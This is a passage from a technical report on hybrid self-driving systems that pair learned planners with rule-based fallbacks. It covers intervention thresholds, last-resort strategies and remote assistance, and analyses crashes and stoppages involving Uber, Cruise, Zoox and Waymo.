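Bansal and colleagues accept the extra risk because neither design's guarantee covers a double failure. How much this matters depends on how often the two functions fail together. Their graph shows whether one function feeds another, but two functions without a connecting path can still use the same sensors. In the tests, both were part of the same network, TransFuser++. Glare or an unfamiliar road surface could plausibly affect lane and obstacle detection at the same time, which would make double failures more common than if the two functions failed independently.

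The researchers tested the designs in CARLA on streets with no other traffic. To simulate the network missing an obstacle, they recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each system drove ten times in each of two situations.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle close to the car's lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 collisions | 10 routes completed |
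| Perception Simplex | No collisions, no routes completed | 1 route completed |
| Synergistic Simplex | No collisions, no routes completed | 7 routes completed |

The car never hit the obstacle beside the lane. The lane information removed most of the unnecessary stops in that situation without reducing the protection against an obstacle ahead. In the first situation, the test ended as soon as the car stopped, so the car could not complete the route after an emergency stop.

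In Synergistic Simplex, the checker can also send the obstacle's position to the learned planner and request a new plan before overriding it. The car follows the new plan if it passes the check and brakes if it doesn't. TransFuser++ can't accept such a request, so Bansal and colleagues tested this part separately with another planner in nuPlan. The car completed 29 of 39 runs, and in those 29 the planner changed lanes before the point where the checker would have braked.

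This could let the car pass a wreck that the learned software has missed, instead of stopping indefinitely, provided that the planner finds a way around it early enough. The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away from the car. It covers the wreck, but not an oncoming car in the other lane or a child running into the road.

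## Setting how cautious the system should be

Every check, switch and emergency brake has a setting that determines how much risk justifies overriding the learned planner, and engineers have to choose it. If the threshold is too high, the car has crashes that the fallback could have prevented, but if it is too low, the car brakes unnecessarily, holds up traffic and sometimes gets hit from behind.

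### When an intervention is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the learned planner causes a serious failure in the present scene if it stays in control, and q the chance that the fallback does so if it takes over. H is the harm from a serious failure and c is the cost of intervening, in the same units. Leaving the planner in control has an expected cost of pH. Switching has an expected cost of qH + c, because the car pays c whether or not anything goes wrong. The system should therefore intervene when

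pH > qH + c, which is the same as p > q + c/H

Suppose a serious failure is 2,000 times as bad as an intervention, so c/H = 0.0005. If the rules are reliable in this scene, with a failure probability of q = 0.001, the threshold q + c/H is 0.0015. If the rules are unreliable, with q = 0.01, the threshold is 0.0105, seven times as high. The rules should take over from a planner with a 0.005 chance of failure in the first case, but not in the second.

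In both cases, q makes up most of the threshold. Doubling c would raise the second threshold only from 0.0105 to 0.011, so an engineer who isn't sure how heavily to weigh a minute's delay can still get the decision roughly right, but can get it badly wrong by assuming that the fallback works equally well everywhere.

The value of c should cover only the drawbacks that every intervention has, such as delay and discomfort. The chance that hard braking leads to a serious rear-end collision belongs in q. Counting it in both places would make the system too reluctant to brake.

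The formula compares only two options, but a car usually has more. In that case, it should pick the response with the lowest total of expected harm and cost. Here are some invented figures, with everything divided by H:

| Response | Chance of serious failure | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.0030 | 0 | 0.0030 |
| Slow gently | 0.0015 | 0.0001 | 0.0016 |
| Brake hard | 0.0010 | 0.0015 | 0.0025 |

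A system that could only continue or brake hard would brake hard. If it can also slow gently, it can remove most of the same risk with a fifteenth of the penalty. Gentle slowing is also worth using at a much lower level of risk, so the car can start slowing before it has good evidence of danger.

### Why unfamiliarity raises both chances

An unfamiliar scene raises p because the learned planner was trained on few similar recordings. It often raises q too, because it can make the measurements and forecasts that the rules rely on less accurate.

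Suppose an unfamiliar scene raises p, the planner's probability of failure, from 0.0005 to 0.008. If q stays at 0.001, the threshold is 0.0015 and the fallback should take over. If the scene also raises q from 0.001 to 0.01, the threshold is 0.0105 and the planner should stay in control. An unfamiliarity alarm would give the same warning in both cases.

Smoke could plausibly have this double effect. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2026) from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes how an empty car drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke in June 2026, then braked hard while trying to steer away. A rule against hitting fire engines would have been little use while the smoke hid them.

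When p and q are both high, switching from one component to the other helps little. Slowing down helps more, because it reduces the harm from a crash whichever component is in control.

False alarms also affect the decision. For the hypothetical detector described earlier, only about 0.94% of alarms were real. If the learned planner fails in 10% of unfamiliar scenes and almost never in familiar ones, its average chance of failure after an alarm is 0.0094 × 0.10, or about 0.0009. This is below even the lower threshold of 0.0015, so the alarm alone wouldn't justify an intervention. If half the alarms were real, the chance of failure would be 0.05, and the fallback should take over under either threshold.

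### Harm from too much caution

Sudden braking has injured some of the test drivers who sit in self-driving cars to take over if the software fails. According to Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers*, many of the injuries in US Occupational Safety and Health Administration records that TechCrunch examined involved hard braking. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reports at least 24 injuries at Waymo and Zoox over 2024 and 2025, some of which kept people off work for months. Mogg (2026), in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, reports that 11 of the 2025 injuries occurred at a Waymo contractor, and that in some of those cases the car had braked hard for no clear reason.

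Not all of this was excess caution. One injury that Richman describes followed hard braking for children in the car's path, which may well have been the right decision despite the injury. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* adds that some sudden stops at Zoox happened because software shut down, and that narrow reporting rules leave the records incomplete. Without the number of miles driven, a total also can't show how often such injuries happen.

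Unnecessary braking can also hurt people outside the car. In May 2024, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation after two Toyota Highlanders running Zoox's software braked suddenly and were each hit from behind by a motorcyclist, who had minor injuries. Zoox recalled the software on 258 vehicles in March 2025. According to the recall notice (NHTSA, 2025), the car might brake hard unexpectedly when a cyclist enters a nearby crosswalk or a motorcyclist approaches quickly from behind. Software versions released from November 2024 onwards include the fix (Claims Journal, 2025).

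Zoox (2025) argued that the braking was not a defect because the situations were unlikely and the resulting harm was small. It also reported no further cases after April 2024. NHTSA, the regulator, concluded when it closed the investigation that such braking can increase the risk of a collision. In terms of the formula, they disagreed mostly about how much unexpected braking raises q, and how much harm follows when it does.

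Harmless objects can trigger the same response. Engadget says phantom debris often causes sudden braking, and cites University of California, Irvine research that found self-driving cars often make dangerous stops for harmless objects at the roadside. An object left on a pavement could stop a line of traffic, and a wider safety margin around unknown objects would make this more common.

The cost c can't be a constant, because stopping does much more harm in some situations than in others. On an empty road, it may delay a passenger by ten seconds. *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (Yarin and Anand, 2026) describes a Waymo car that held up an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, until a police officer got in and moved the car. It also reports that federal regulators have told the industry in writing to stop obstructing emergency responders. If c for stopping in front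 of an ambulance is twenty times its value in the first example, c/H is 0.01, and the threshold with reliable rules rises from 0.0015 to 0.011.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed crashes over a period in which Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles. Other drivers' serious mistakes caused many of them. The Waymo cars' own mistakes were almost always excessive caution, such as stopping on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. But a list of crashes leaves out those that caution prevented, so it can't show whether Waymo should make its cars bolder. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. A cautious car with a record this good could still improve by braking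 less.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had delayed braking to limit false alarms. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car was travelling at 45 mph at night on a dry, lit road. Its software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. It kept tracking her but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for the car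 to stop.

Uber's car could still have slowed down, but a feature called action suppression delayed any planned braking for one second while the system alerted the human operator. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that Uber's engineers had added this delay to avoid extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms.

A rough calculation shows what a second is worth. At 20 m/s, about 45 mph, a car with 1.2 seconds to go is 24 metres from the pedestrian. If it brakes immediately at an assumed 7 metres per second squared, its speed at impact is

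√(20² − 2 × 7 × 24) = 8 m/s

or 29 km/h. If it waits one second, only 4 metres remain and it hits her at 18.5 m/s, or 67 km/h. The energy of the moving car at impact is 16% of its original value in the first case and 86% in the second. This isn't a reconstruction of the crash, and real brakes take a moment to build up force, but it shows how much a short delay can matter even when a collision is certain.

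The simple threshold formula would also have got this case wrong. If a collision will happen whatever the car does, then p and q both equal 1, and p can never exceed q + c/H. The formula therefore never recommends braking. The mistake comes from treating all serious failures as equally harmful. With separate harms for the two options, the rule becomes

p·H_planner > q·H_fallback + c

and the car should brake whenever the reduction in harm is worth more than c. Uber's design had much the same flaw. It ruled out emergency braking when a crash was no longer avoidable, and the NTSB found that this increased the risk of testing on public roads.

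Uber's fallback in those last moments was the operator, so q depended on whether she was watching the road. She was looking down towards her phone until about one second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and for failing to guard against operators losing attention, a known effect of supervising an automated system. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. After the crash, it made both available again while its software was driving.

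The crash therefore had several causes, and removing the one-second delay might not have saved the woman's life. But the delay was reasonable only if the human could be relied on, and Uber had not made sure of that. Gentle slowing could have helped much earlier, since the car spent more than four seconds tracking an object it could not classify reliably. Slowing to 15 m/s would have cut its stopping distance from 29 metres to 16.

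### A measured trade-off in a power network

Few driving studies publish results for a whole range of caution settings. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, did so for a simulated electricity distribution network. The learned controller, which set generators, batteries and other equipment, was trained by reinforcement learning rather than imitation, so the results apply to imitation learning only by analogy.

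Its fallback was an optimiser that uses the network's equations to find the cheapest settings for the next time step within the modelled limits. To decide when to switch, Zhang trained several neural networks to predict the long-run results of the controller's actions, and used their disagreement to measure how unfamiliar a situation was. Zhang collected critical cases in which the controller had performed much worse than a reference controller, and set the alarm threshold so that the alarm would miss a chosen fraction of them. With 100 critical cases and a fraction of 10%, for example, the threshold would be low enough to catch about 90.

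Two settings show the trade-off:

| Critical calibration cases allowed to escape | Test episodes with fallback | Critical constraint-cost gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

The constraint-cost gap is how much more the learned controller was penalized than the reference for breaking voltage and load limits. Each of the first 61.5 percentage points of fallback removed an average of 1.4 points of this gap, while each of the next 14.3 removed only 0.4. Whether those additional fallbacks are worthwhile depends on what a fallback costs and how much damage an overload does, neither of which is shown by the curve.

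The fallback intervened in three-quarters of episodes, but the tests mostly covered abnormal conditions, such as false sensor readings and unfamiliar patterns of demand. It would presumably intervene less often in normal operation.

More caution did not worsen performance in this study. At the more cautious setting, the fallback also removed 90.7% of the gap in reward, which measures operating cost. In the critical cases, the learned controller did badly on both counts and the optimiser did better. The equations for electrical flow still hold on unusual days, so an unfamiliar pattern of demand need not raise q much. Driving rules that depend on predicting what other people will do lack this advantage.

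Zhang also found that a good detector of unfamiliarity can be a poor guide to when intervention will help. Four standard detectors based on density or distance separated unfamiliar episodes from familiar ones about as well as the disagreement measure did. But the disagreement measure had a correlation of 0.46 with the controller's extra constraint cost, compared with 0.04 to 0.11 for the other four. A switch based on one of those four would often have taken over in strange but harmless conditions. The correlations varied a lot between trained models, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

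### What engineers can adjust

Engineers have several ways to make a hybrid system more cautious, and most of them work on a planner that has already finished training.

| Control | Effect of a more cautious setting | Retraining needed? | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | Rules have more influence, mostly where data is thin | No | Errors in the rules matter more |
| Alarm threshold | The fallback takes over at a lower level of unfamiliarity | No | More false alarms |
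| Safety margins | The check rejects plans that pass closer to obstacles | No | The car refuses narrow gaps, even on familiar roads |
| Length of look-ahead | The check finds conflicts earlier | Usually not | More false conflicts, more computation |
| Penalties during training | The planner itself learns to avoid more risks | Yes | May worsen behaviour that other penalties cover |

The alarm threshold is the easiest to connect to the decision formula. Engineers can record how often the planner fails at each level of the unfamiliarity score, then set the threshold at the level where p reaches q + c/H. But the same score can mean different things in different networks, so Zhang set a separate threshold for each trained model. Engineers would therefore need a new threshold each time they retrain the planner.

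Adjusting the prior weight changes the decision more gradually, but it sets no firm limit on risk. Raising the weight also increases the effect of any errors in the rules' traffic forecast.

Safety margins apply to every plan, whether or not the scene is familiar, and small changes to them can have abrupt effects. Suppose the gap beside the wreck is 3 metres wide and the car is 2 metres wide, leaving half a metre on each side. The car can pass if the required margin is 0.4 metres, but not at any speed if it is 0.6 metres. A margin that shrinks at low speed would let the car creep through while keeping it well away from obstacles at high speed. The assumed braking rates and response times in a following-distance rule are also margins, and can nearly double the required following distance.

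A longer look-ahead gives the car more time to react but relies more heavily on forecasts. If another car accelerates steadily at a, a constant-velocity forecast is wrong by ½at² after t seconds. At 2 metres per second squared, the error is 4 metres after 2 seconds, 16 metres after 4 and 64 metres after 8. A check that looks 8 seconds ahead and relies on this forecast will reject many good plans and accept some bad ones. A system could still look further ahead for a stationary wreck than for moving traffic. The check is also limited to the length of trajectory the planner produces, and extending a three-second plan to six seconds would usually require retraining.

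Penalties work differently because they change what the planner proposes. Zhang doubled the penalty for voltage violations relative to the penalty for overloads and retrained the power controller. Voltage violations halved, from 0.0046 to 0.0023, but the overload measure rose from 5.6 to 9.1, though the overload figures varied widely. A team that gets this balance wrong has to retrain the planner, whereas it can change an alarm threshold in a minute. It has to test the car after either change, because a car that brakes earlier will meet different situations.

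### When both safety and performance improve

Turning a control usually exchanges one kind of error for another. A better component can reduce both. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 scenes are dangerous. In those, the learned planner fails 10% of the time and the fallback 2%, while neither fails in the remaining 9,900. An existing detector has two possible settings, and a better one is also available:

| System | Dangerous scenes caught | Unnecessary interventions | Expected failures |
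|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Existing detector, high threshold | 50 | 50 | 6 |
| Existing detector, low threshold | 90 | 900 | 2.8 |
| Better detector | 90 | 50 | 2.8 |

Lowering the threshold only moves the system along its trade-off curve, but it may still be the right choice. It prevents 3.2 more failures and adds 890 interventions, which is worthwhile if c/H is below about 0.0036. The earlier figure of 0.0005 is well below that. The better detector prevents as many failures as the lower threshold does, without the 850 extra false alarms.

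A better fallback can also improve both safety and progress. If the only fallback at the wreck is to stop, more caution means more waiting. If the fallback can also pass slowly when the other lane is clear, the car avoids the crash and still gets past. Both q and c fall, which justifies intervening more often. Choosing between two planners can have a similar effect when one produces a good plan in scenes where the other doesn't, as in Mosaic's results with crashed cars.

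The largest gains are possible where the learned planner is both dangerous and inefficient, as Zhang's controller was in its critical cases. The choice is harder when the planner is fast but risky, because making it safer will usually slow it down. SafetyNet, for instance, greatly reduced collisions but also drove more passively.

A hybrid system may have a lower collision rate than one trained only by imitation just because it drives more cautiously. To test this, engineers can adjust both systems until they make equal progress on the same routes, then compare their failures. If the hybrid still fails less often, the rules provide a benefit that slower driving alone would not.

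## Choosing a last resort

Every design described so far can reach a point where none of its plans passes the checks. The car keeps moving in the meantime, covering 14 metres a second at 50 km/h, so engineers have to choose in advance what it will do. Most choose braking, as in Mosaic's emergency stop. They also have to decide where the car may stop and what must happen before it moves again, and mistakes in these decisions have caused serious harm.

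### A ladder of four steps

When hard limits rule out every candidate action, Zhong and colleagues have their robot try four steps in order:

1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified for every state in which the robot may operate.
2. Recover, by reversing a short way to the last state that offered an acceptable action.
3. Replan, with more candidates, more variety among them and a shorter look-ahead.
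4. Ask a person to take over by remote control, and save the recording for later study.

The first step, the braking manoeuvre, should always be available, because one of the hard limits requires that the robot can still carry it out after each action. The later steps therefore make most sense as ways to get a stopped robot moving again.

Replanning widens the search but keeps the hard limits, so the new candidates must pass the same check as the old ones. Engineers could also relax the limits, for example by letting a car pass the wreck with 30 centimetres of clearance instead of 50. That would free more stuck cars, but it would remove part of the safety margin when the system is already having difficulty. The shorter look-ahead already relaxes the check a little, since a plan that hits something after 1.5 seconds passes a check that covers only one second. The braking requirement limits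 this risk.

In simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 600 episodes per configuration, the hard limits prevented most collisions but left the robot stuck more often:

| Share of episodes | Learned policy alone | With hard limits | With hard limits and learned ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 54% | 55% | 62% |
| Collision | 18% | 4% | 3% |
| Stuck | 12% | 17% | 9% |
| Human intervention | 21% | 15% | 12% |
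| Ladder used | 0% | 11% | 8% |

Ranking the remaining actions by predicted progress and risk reduced the number of stuck episodes to below its original level. The robot made better choices earlier, so it needed its last resort less often. Zhong and colleagues argue that developers should report how often a robot reaches each step, because a robot that stops constantly can look very safe. Their own results give one figure for all the steps combined, so they don't show how often a stop was enough.

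### What each step assumes

A robot arm has no traffic behind it. On a road, each step depends on more of the surroundings, and a car has the further option of pulling over:

| Last resort | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in the lane | The road ahead is clear for the stopping distance, and vehicles behind can stop too | A motorcyclist hits the car from behind |
| Pull over | The car knows where the road edge is, and nothing is in the way, including underneath | The car drags something it has hit |
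| Retreat | The space the car has just left is still empty | Another car has stopped close behind |
| Replan | An acceptable plan exists, and the first search missed it | Every way past is blocked |
| Ask a person | The car can wait safely, the connection works and someone is free to answer | Many cars ask at once |

At the wreck beside the solid line, the car can combine these steps. It first stops. If it is too close to steer around the wreck and nobody has pulled up behind it, it backs up a few metres. It then searches again with paths that reach further to the side. If a rule still forbids crossing the line, a person can look at the scene and allow an exception. None of this is urgent once the car has stopped, so it has time to check each assumption before moving.

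### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) later released a report it had commissioned, which includes a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the report's several timelines and draws safety lessons that were outside the report's scope.

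A human-driven Nissan in the next lane struck the woman first, at about 35 km/h, and threw her into the Cruise car's path. She landed there 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car hit her at 30 km/h. The car sent its braking command only 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only by starting to brake the moment she landed, and that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that the car had tracked both her and the Nissan and could have recognised the danger earlier.

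The car's next decisions had nothing to do with reaction time:

| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | The car starts moving again to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see the car already pulling over |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers a stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to its final stop |

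Between the two stops, it dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

Cruise's software had more than one response to a collision. An emergency stop would have kept the car where it was, but after a side collision the rule was to stop in the outermost lane. The software had lost track of the woman's exact position, so it classified the impact as a side collision and followed that rule. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software determined that the car still had to move. Exponent calls the misclassification the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. If the software had got either one right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

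Pulling over is reasonable after a scrape between two cars, but the rule evidently wasn't designed for a person trapped under the car whom the software could no longer locate. Koopman reports that some Cruise staff considered it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a crash. But the left side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them.

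The car finally stopped because of a much simpler measurement. Her body was resisting the car's movement and one wheel was turning more than the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car's motion. The software never identified that someone was underneath. Without the fault response, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet, according to Koopman.

Stopping first, as in Zhong and colleagues' ladder, would not have been enough to protect the pedestrian. The Cruise car stopped first and then moved again, and the ladder's second step also moves the robot. The hard limits would allow that movement if the robot's sensors showed free space, and Zhong and colleagues' guarantee does not cover sensor blind spots. The system therefore needs a separate condition for moving again after a collision.

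Koopman proposes that the car not move until it has accounted for every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who might be underneath, and that after a collision it wait briefly for remote staff. The earlier cost formula supports this. If dragging a trapped person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for another half-minute, waiting is worthwhile when the chance that someone is under the car exceeds 1 in 10,000. The chance is far higher for a car that has just hit an unidentified object in a crosswalk area. Remote staff connected about three seconds after the car moved off, and one of them had seen the woman land on the bonnet in the delayed video.

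Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed the car to clear the road so quickly because its robotaxis had been criticized for blocking traffic. This is conjecture, but Cruise did face that criticism, and later events elsewhere show why cities object to stopped cars.

### When many cars stop at once

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm, and that a surge of these requests had delayed the answers. In 2026, at least 100 robotaxis stopped in Wuhan.

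Waymo says its engineers had foreseen dark traffic lights and written a suitable rule, but the cars had difficulty because they met so many at once. Suppose a company has 600 cars and 20 remote staff, and each request from a car takes 30 seconds to answer. The staff can then answer 40 requests a minute. If each car sends one request an hour at random times, the staff receive an average of 10 a minute, and few cars wait long. If all 600 cars send a request at once, the last one waits 15 minutes for an answer. By then, the first cars may have reached another dark junction and sent another request.

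Safety figures for individual cars can hide this problem. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 spends 0.1% of its time stopped in a traffic lane, independently of the others. On average, one car is blocking a lane at any moment. Now suppose a shared fault also stops the whole fleet in traffic lanes for one hour a year. The share of time each car spends stopped rises only from 0.1% to about 0.111%, even though all 1,000 cars block lanes at once during that hour.

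The harm also grows faster than the number of stopped cars. Drivers can usually get around one stopped car. If ten cars block every lane of a street and the streets parallel to it, drivers can't get around them, and recovery crews may not be able to reach them. The cost c of a stop therefore depends on how many other cars have stopped nearby, and that number isn't available to a car that chooses its action alone.

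A fleet operator can supply that information and change the cars' behaviour before the streets fill up. For example, it could stop sending cars into an area without power and tell those already there to park at the kerb. Each car also needs a rule for when the operator doesn't respond. After 30 seconds at a dark signal, it might treat the junction as a four-way stop if its view is clear, and otherwise park away from the junction. This rule has to work without a network connection, because the event that stops the cars may also disrupt the network.

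Pulling over is a good last resort for a car that is waiting at a dark signal and hasn't touched anything. It was a terrible one after the Cruise collision, because a car that has just hit something may have a person underneath.

### Asking a person

Asking for help can mean handing over control or getting advice. The last step of Zhong and colleagues' ladder is remote driving, in which a person controls the robot directly. Waymo describes its remote staff as giving advice, answering the car's questions about confusing scenes while the car's software remains in control of the driving.

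Remote advice works better than remote driving over a slow connection. If the video to a remote driver and the commands back take a combined half second, a car moving at 5 m/s covers 2.5 metres before it responds to anything the driver sees. An adviser who says that a wreck will not move can safely be several seconds late, because the car is stopped and checks for oncoming traffic itself. But the car's software must be able to act on the advice. If its ban on crossing a solid line is absolute, it will reject the advice to pass.

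Neither kind of help can replace emergency braking. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but that was too late to prevent the dragging. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 70 metres in five seconds. A car should therefore ask for help early, while it can still slow down, or ask after stopping and stay still until it gets an answer.

How well remote assistance works also depends on who answers and what training they have. In a letter published in March 2026, Senator Markey urged NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and reported that his own investigation had found wide variation between companies in the policies, standards and qualifications for this work (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

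### Acting only where plausible models agree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives a mathematical account of when an imitator should ask its demonstrator. The demonstrator is available throughout the imitator's life, and there is no separate training period. The imitator can also learn in a world that never restarts, which matters for a car because it can't undo a collision. Most theory of imitation learning instead assumes repeated attempts from the same kind of starting point.

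The imitator begins with a list of possible demonstrators, each a rule that gives the probability of every action after any history of events. It assigns each a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the real demonstrator acts. It doesn't count its own actions as data, so it can't become more confident by imitating itself.

At each step, the imitator ranks the models by weight and keeps every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. Suppose three models have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With α = 0.05, all three qualify. With α = 0.2, the third is dropped because it would need a weight of at least 0.2. A smaller α keeps more models and makes the imitator more cautious.

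For each action, the imitator then uses the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it:

P(imitator takes action a) = min over plausible models π of π(a)

These probabilities usually sum to less than 1. The imitator uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator, who then chooses the action. With invented figures for the wreck:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Imitator |
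|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at speed | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Pass slowly | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Ask the demonstrator | – | – | – | 0.7 |

The imitator asks 70% of the time and never itself chooses to continue at speed, although its first model gives that action the highest probability. At a junction where all three models give a left turn a probability of one half, the lowest probabilities sum to 1, so the imitator does not ask. It therefore asks in response to a lack of data rather than ordinary variation between drivers. The pessimistic version of Robust Imitative Planning also gives each plan its lowest score from any model, but it always chooses a plan.

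### What the theorem guarantees

If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the lowest probability can't exceed the demonstrator's own. The imitator will then never choose by itself an action that the demonstrator would never take. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true demonstrator stays among the plausible models at every step with probability at least

1 − α/w

where w is the prior weight of the true demonstrator. With w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, this is 99%.

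An imitator that always asked would satisfy this trivially, so they also prove a limit on asking. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, and |A| is the number of available actions, then

E[ Σ θₜ³ ] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

The sum covers an endless future, so it can stay finite only if the probability of asking shrinks towards zero. The imitator may still ask infinitely many times, at ever longer intervals. A further theorem shows that if a bad event would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge, as long as the true demonstrator stays among the plausible models.

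The bounds are far too loose to certify a car. With three actions and the values above, the right-hand side is about 7 × 10¹⁵. At ten decisions a second, the bound would allow the imitator to ask with a probability of at least 0.1 at every step for about 23 billion years. With the same values, the limit on bad events is uninformative, even for a single step, unless the demonstrator's own probability of causing the event is below about 10^(−84,000). Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on α and w is a weakness and don't know whether a better bound is possible.

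The method did much better in a small simulation, in which an imitator learned to choose restaurants for three demanding clients of a travel agency. The imitator had about half a million models and α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. A client needed a recommendation in three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of the recommendations.

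The guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- The true demonstrator is on the list of models. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is often unrealistic.
- The designers choose α well below w, although they don't know w.
- For the result about bad events, the world responds in the same way to an action whoever chose it.
- The demonstrator answers every question before the next step. The definition of the imitator includes this, and there is no action for when nobody replies.

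The last assumption failed in San Francisco, where the answers came late. Copies of the same imitator would make such a surge of requests more likely, because each copy's models would disagree in the same unfamiliar scenes and all the copies would ask for help at once. The theorem limits how often one imitator asks over its lifetime, but a company also needs to know how many cars may ask in the same minute.

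Questions also take up more of a person's time when they arrive separately. Cohen and colleagues describe a method by Hoque and others that starts asking when the estimated error rises above one threshold and continues until the error falls below a lower one. The person answers more questions but has fewer interruptions. This may be a good trade-off for a remote adviser, who has to understand a street scene before answering.

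### Emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews over the preceding months. It had recorded cars driving into active emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters. Some had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. NHTSA called a car that can't deal safely with first responders a danger to the public and rejected the argument that emergency scenes are rare edge cases.

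NHTSA classed the problem as a functional insufficiency, meaning that a system's design is inadequate even if every part works as intended. Koopman applies the same idea to the Cruise crash, in which Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The rules and the perception behind them were inadequate, so replacing a component would not have helped.

NHTSA told developers to make the issue a priority, announced meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions, and said it would use its enforcement powers if they failed to address serious safety concerns. The letter doesn't specify what a car should do when it is unsure. *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the accompanying press release, says the agency has begun work on performance standards for automated vehicles and on new federal safety guidance, which could eventually address this.

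A workable order would be for the car to stay still after any contact until a person has checked, and otherwise to clear the path of an emergency vehicle as soon as it can do so safely. If the car moved out of the way whenever a siren approached, it could repeat the Cruise crash if someone were underneath. Stopping whenever the scene is confusing will not satisfy the regulator, because a stopped car can block a fire engine.

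People at the scene often know which of these applies. In San Francisco, emergency crews arrived eight minutes after the Cruise crash and used the car's communication link to ask remote staff to keep it still while they freed the woman. A bystander had called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors had also done so.

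## Testing the combination and judging a safety claim

A test of a combined system should show whether it is safer than each of its parts, which part is responsible, and how much progress the car gives up. This takes several runs over the same scenes, starting with each planner alone:

| Run | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Learned planner alone | How often it fails without help |
| Rules alone, in control throughout | How often the fallback itself fails |
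| Full combination | Whether it beats the better of the two |
| Combination without the run-time check | How many failures the check prevents |
| Combination with handovers at random moments | Whether the unfamiliarity measure picks useful moments |
| Combination that can only brake | Whether the rule-based planner adds anything to a brake |

In the run with random handovers, the fallback should drive for the same share of the time as in the full combination. If collisions fall equally in both runs, the unfamiliarity measure contributes nothing.

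Each run should change only one thing. Mosaic's shared check worked at all speeds and also came with a stronger brake. A run with the old check and the new brake would have separated the two effects.

### Closed-loop runs and simulated traffic

All of these runs should be closed-loop. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, points out that an open-loop test can't show a trade-off between progress and safety, because the recording fixes how far the car gets. RuleFuser has only open-loop results, so nobody knows how much its rules would delay a car.

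Open-loop accuracy can also be a poor guide to safety. In one of Look's open-loop tests, a rule-based planner stayed closer to the human's path than UniAD's learned planner, with an average error of 0.735 metres compared with 0.947 metres. But by UniAD's own collision measure, the rule-based planner collided more often, in 0.75% of cases compared with 0.28%.

Closed-loop results depend on how the simulated traffic behaves. *TreeIRL* (2025) notes that if the other cars replay their recordings, they may rear-end a simulated car that drives slightly slower than the human did. This makes a cautious fallback look worse than it is. Even in nuPlan's reactive mode, pedestrians and cyclists replay their recordings. A result is more convincing if it holds under several kinds of simulated traffic.

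### Choosing the scenes

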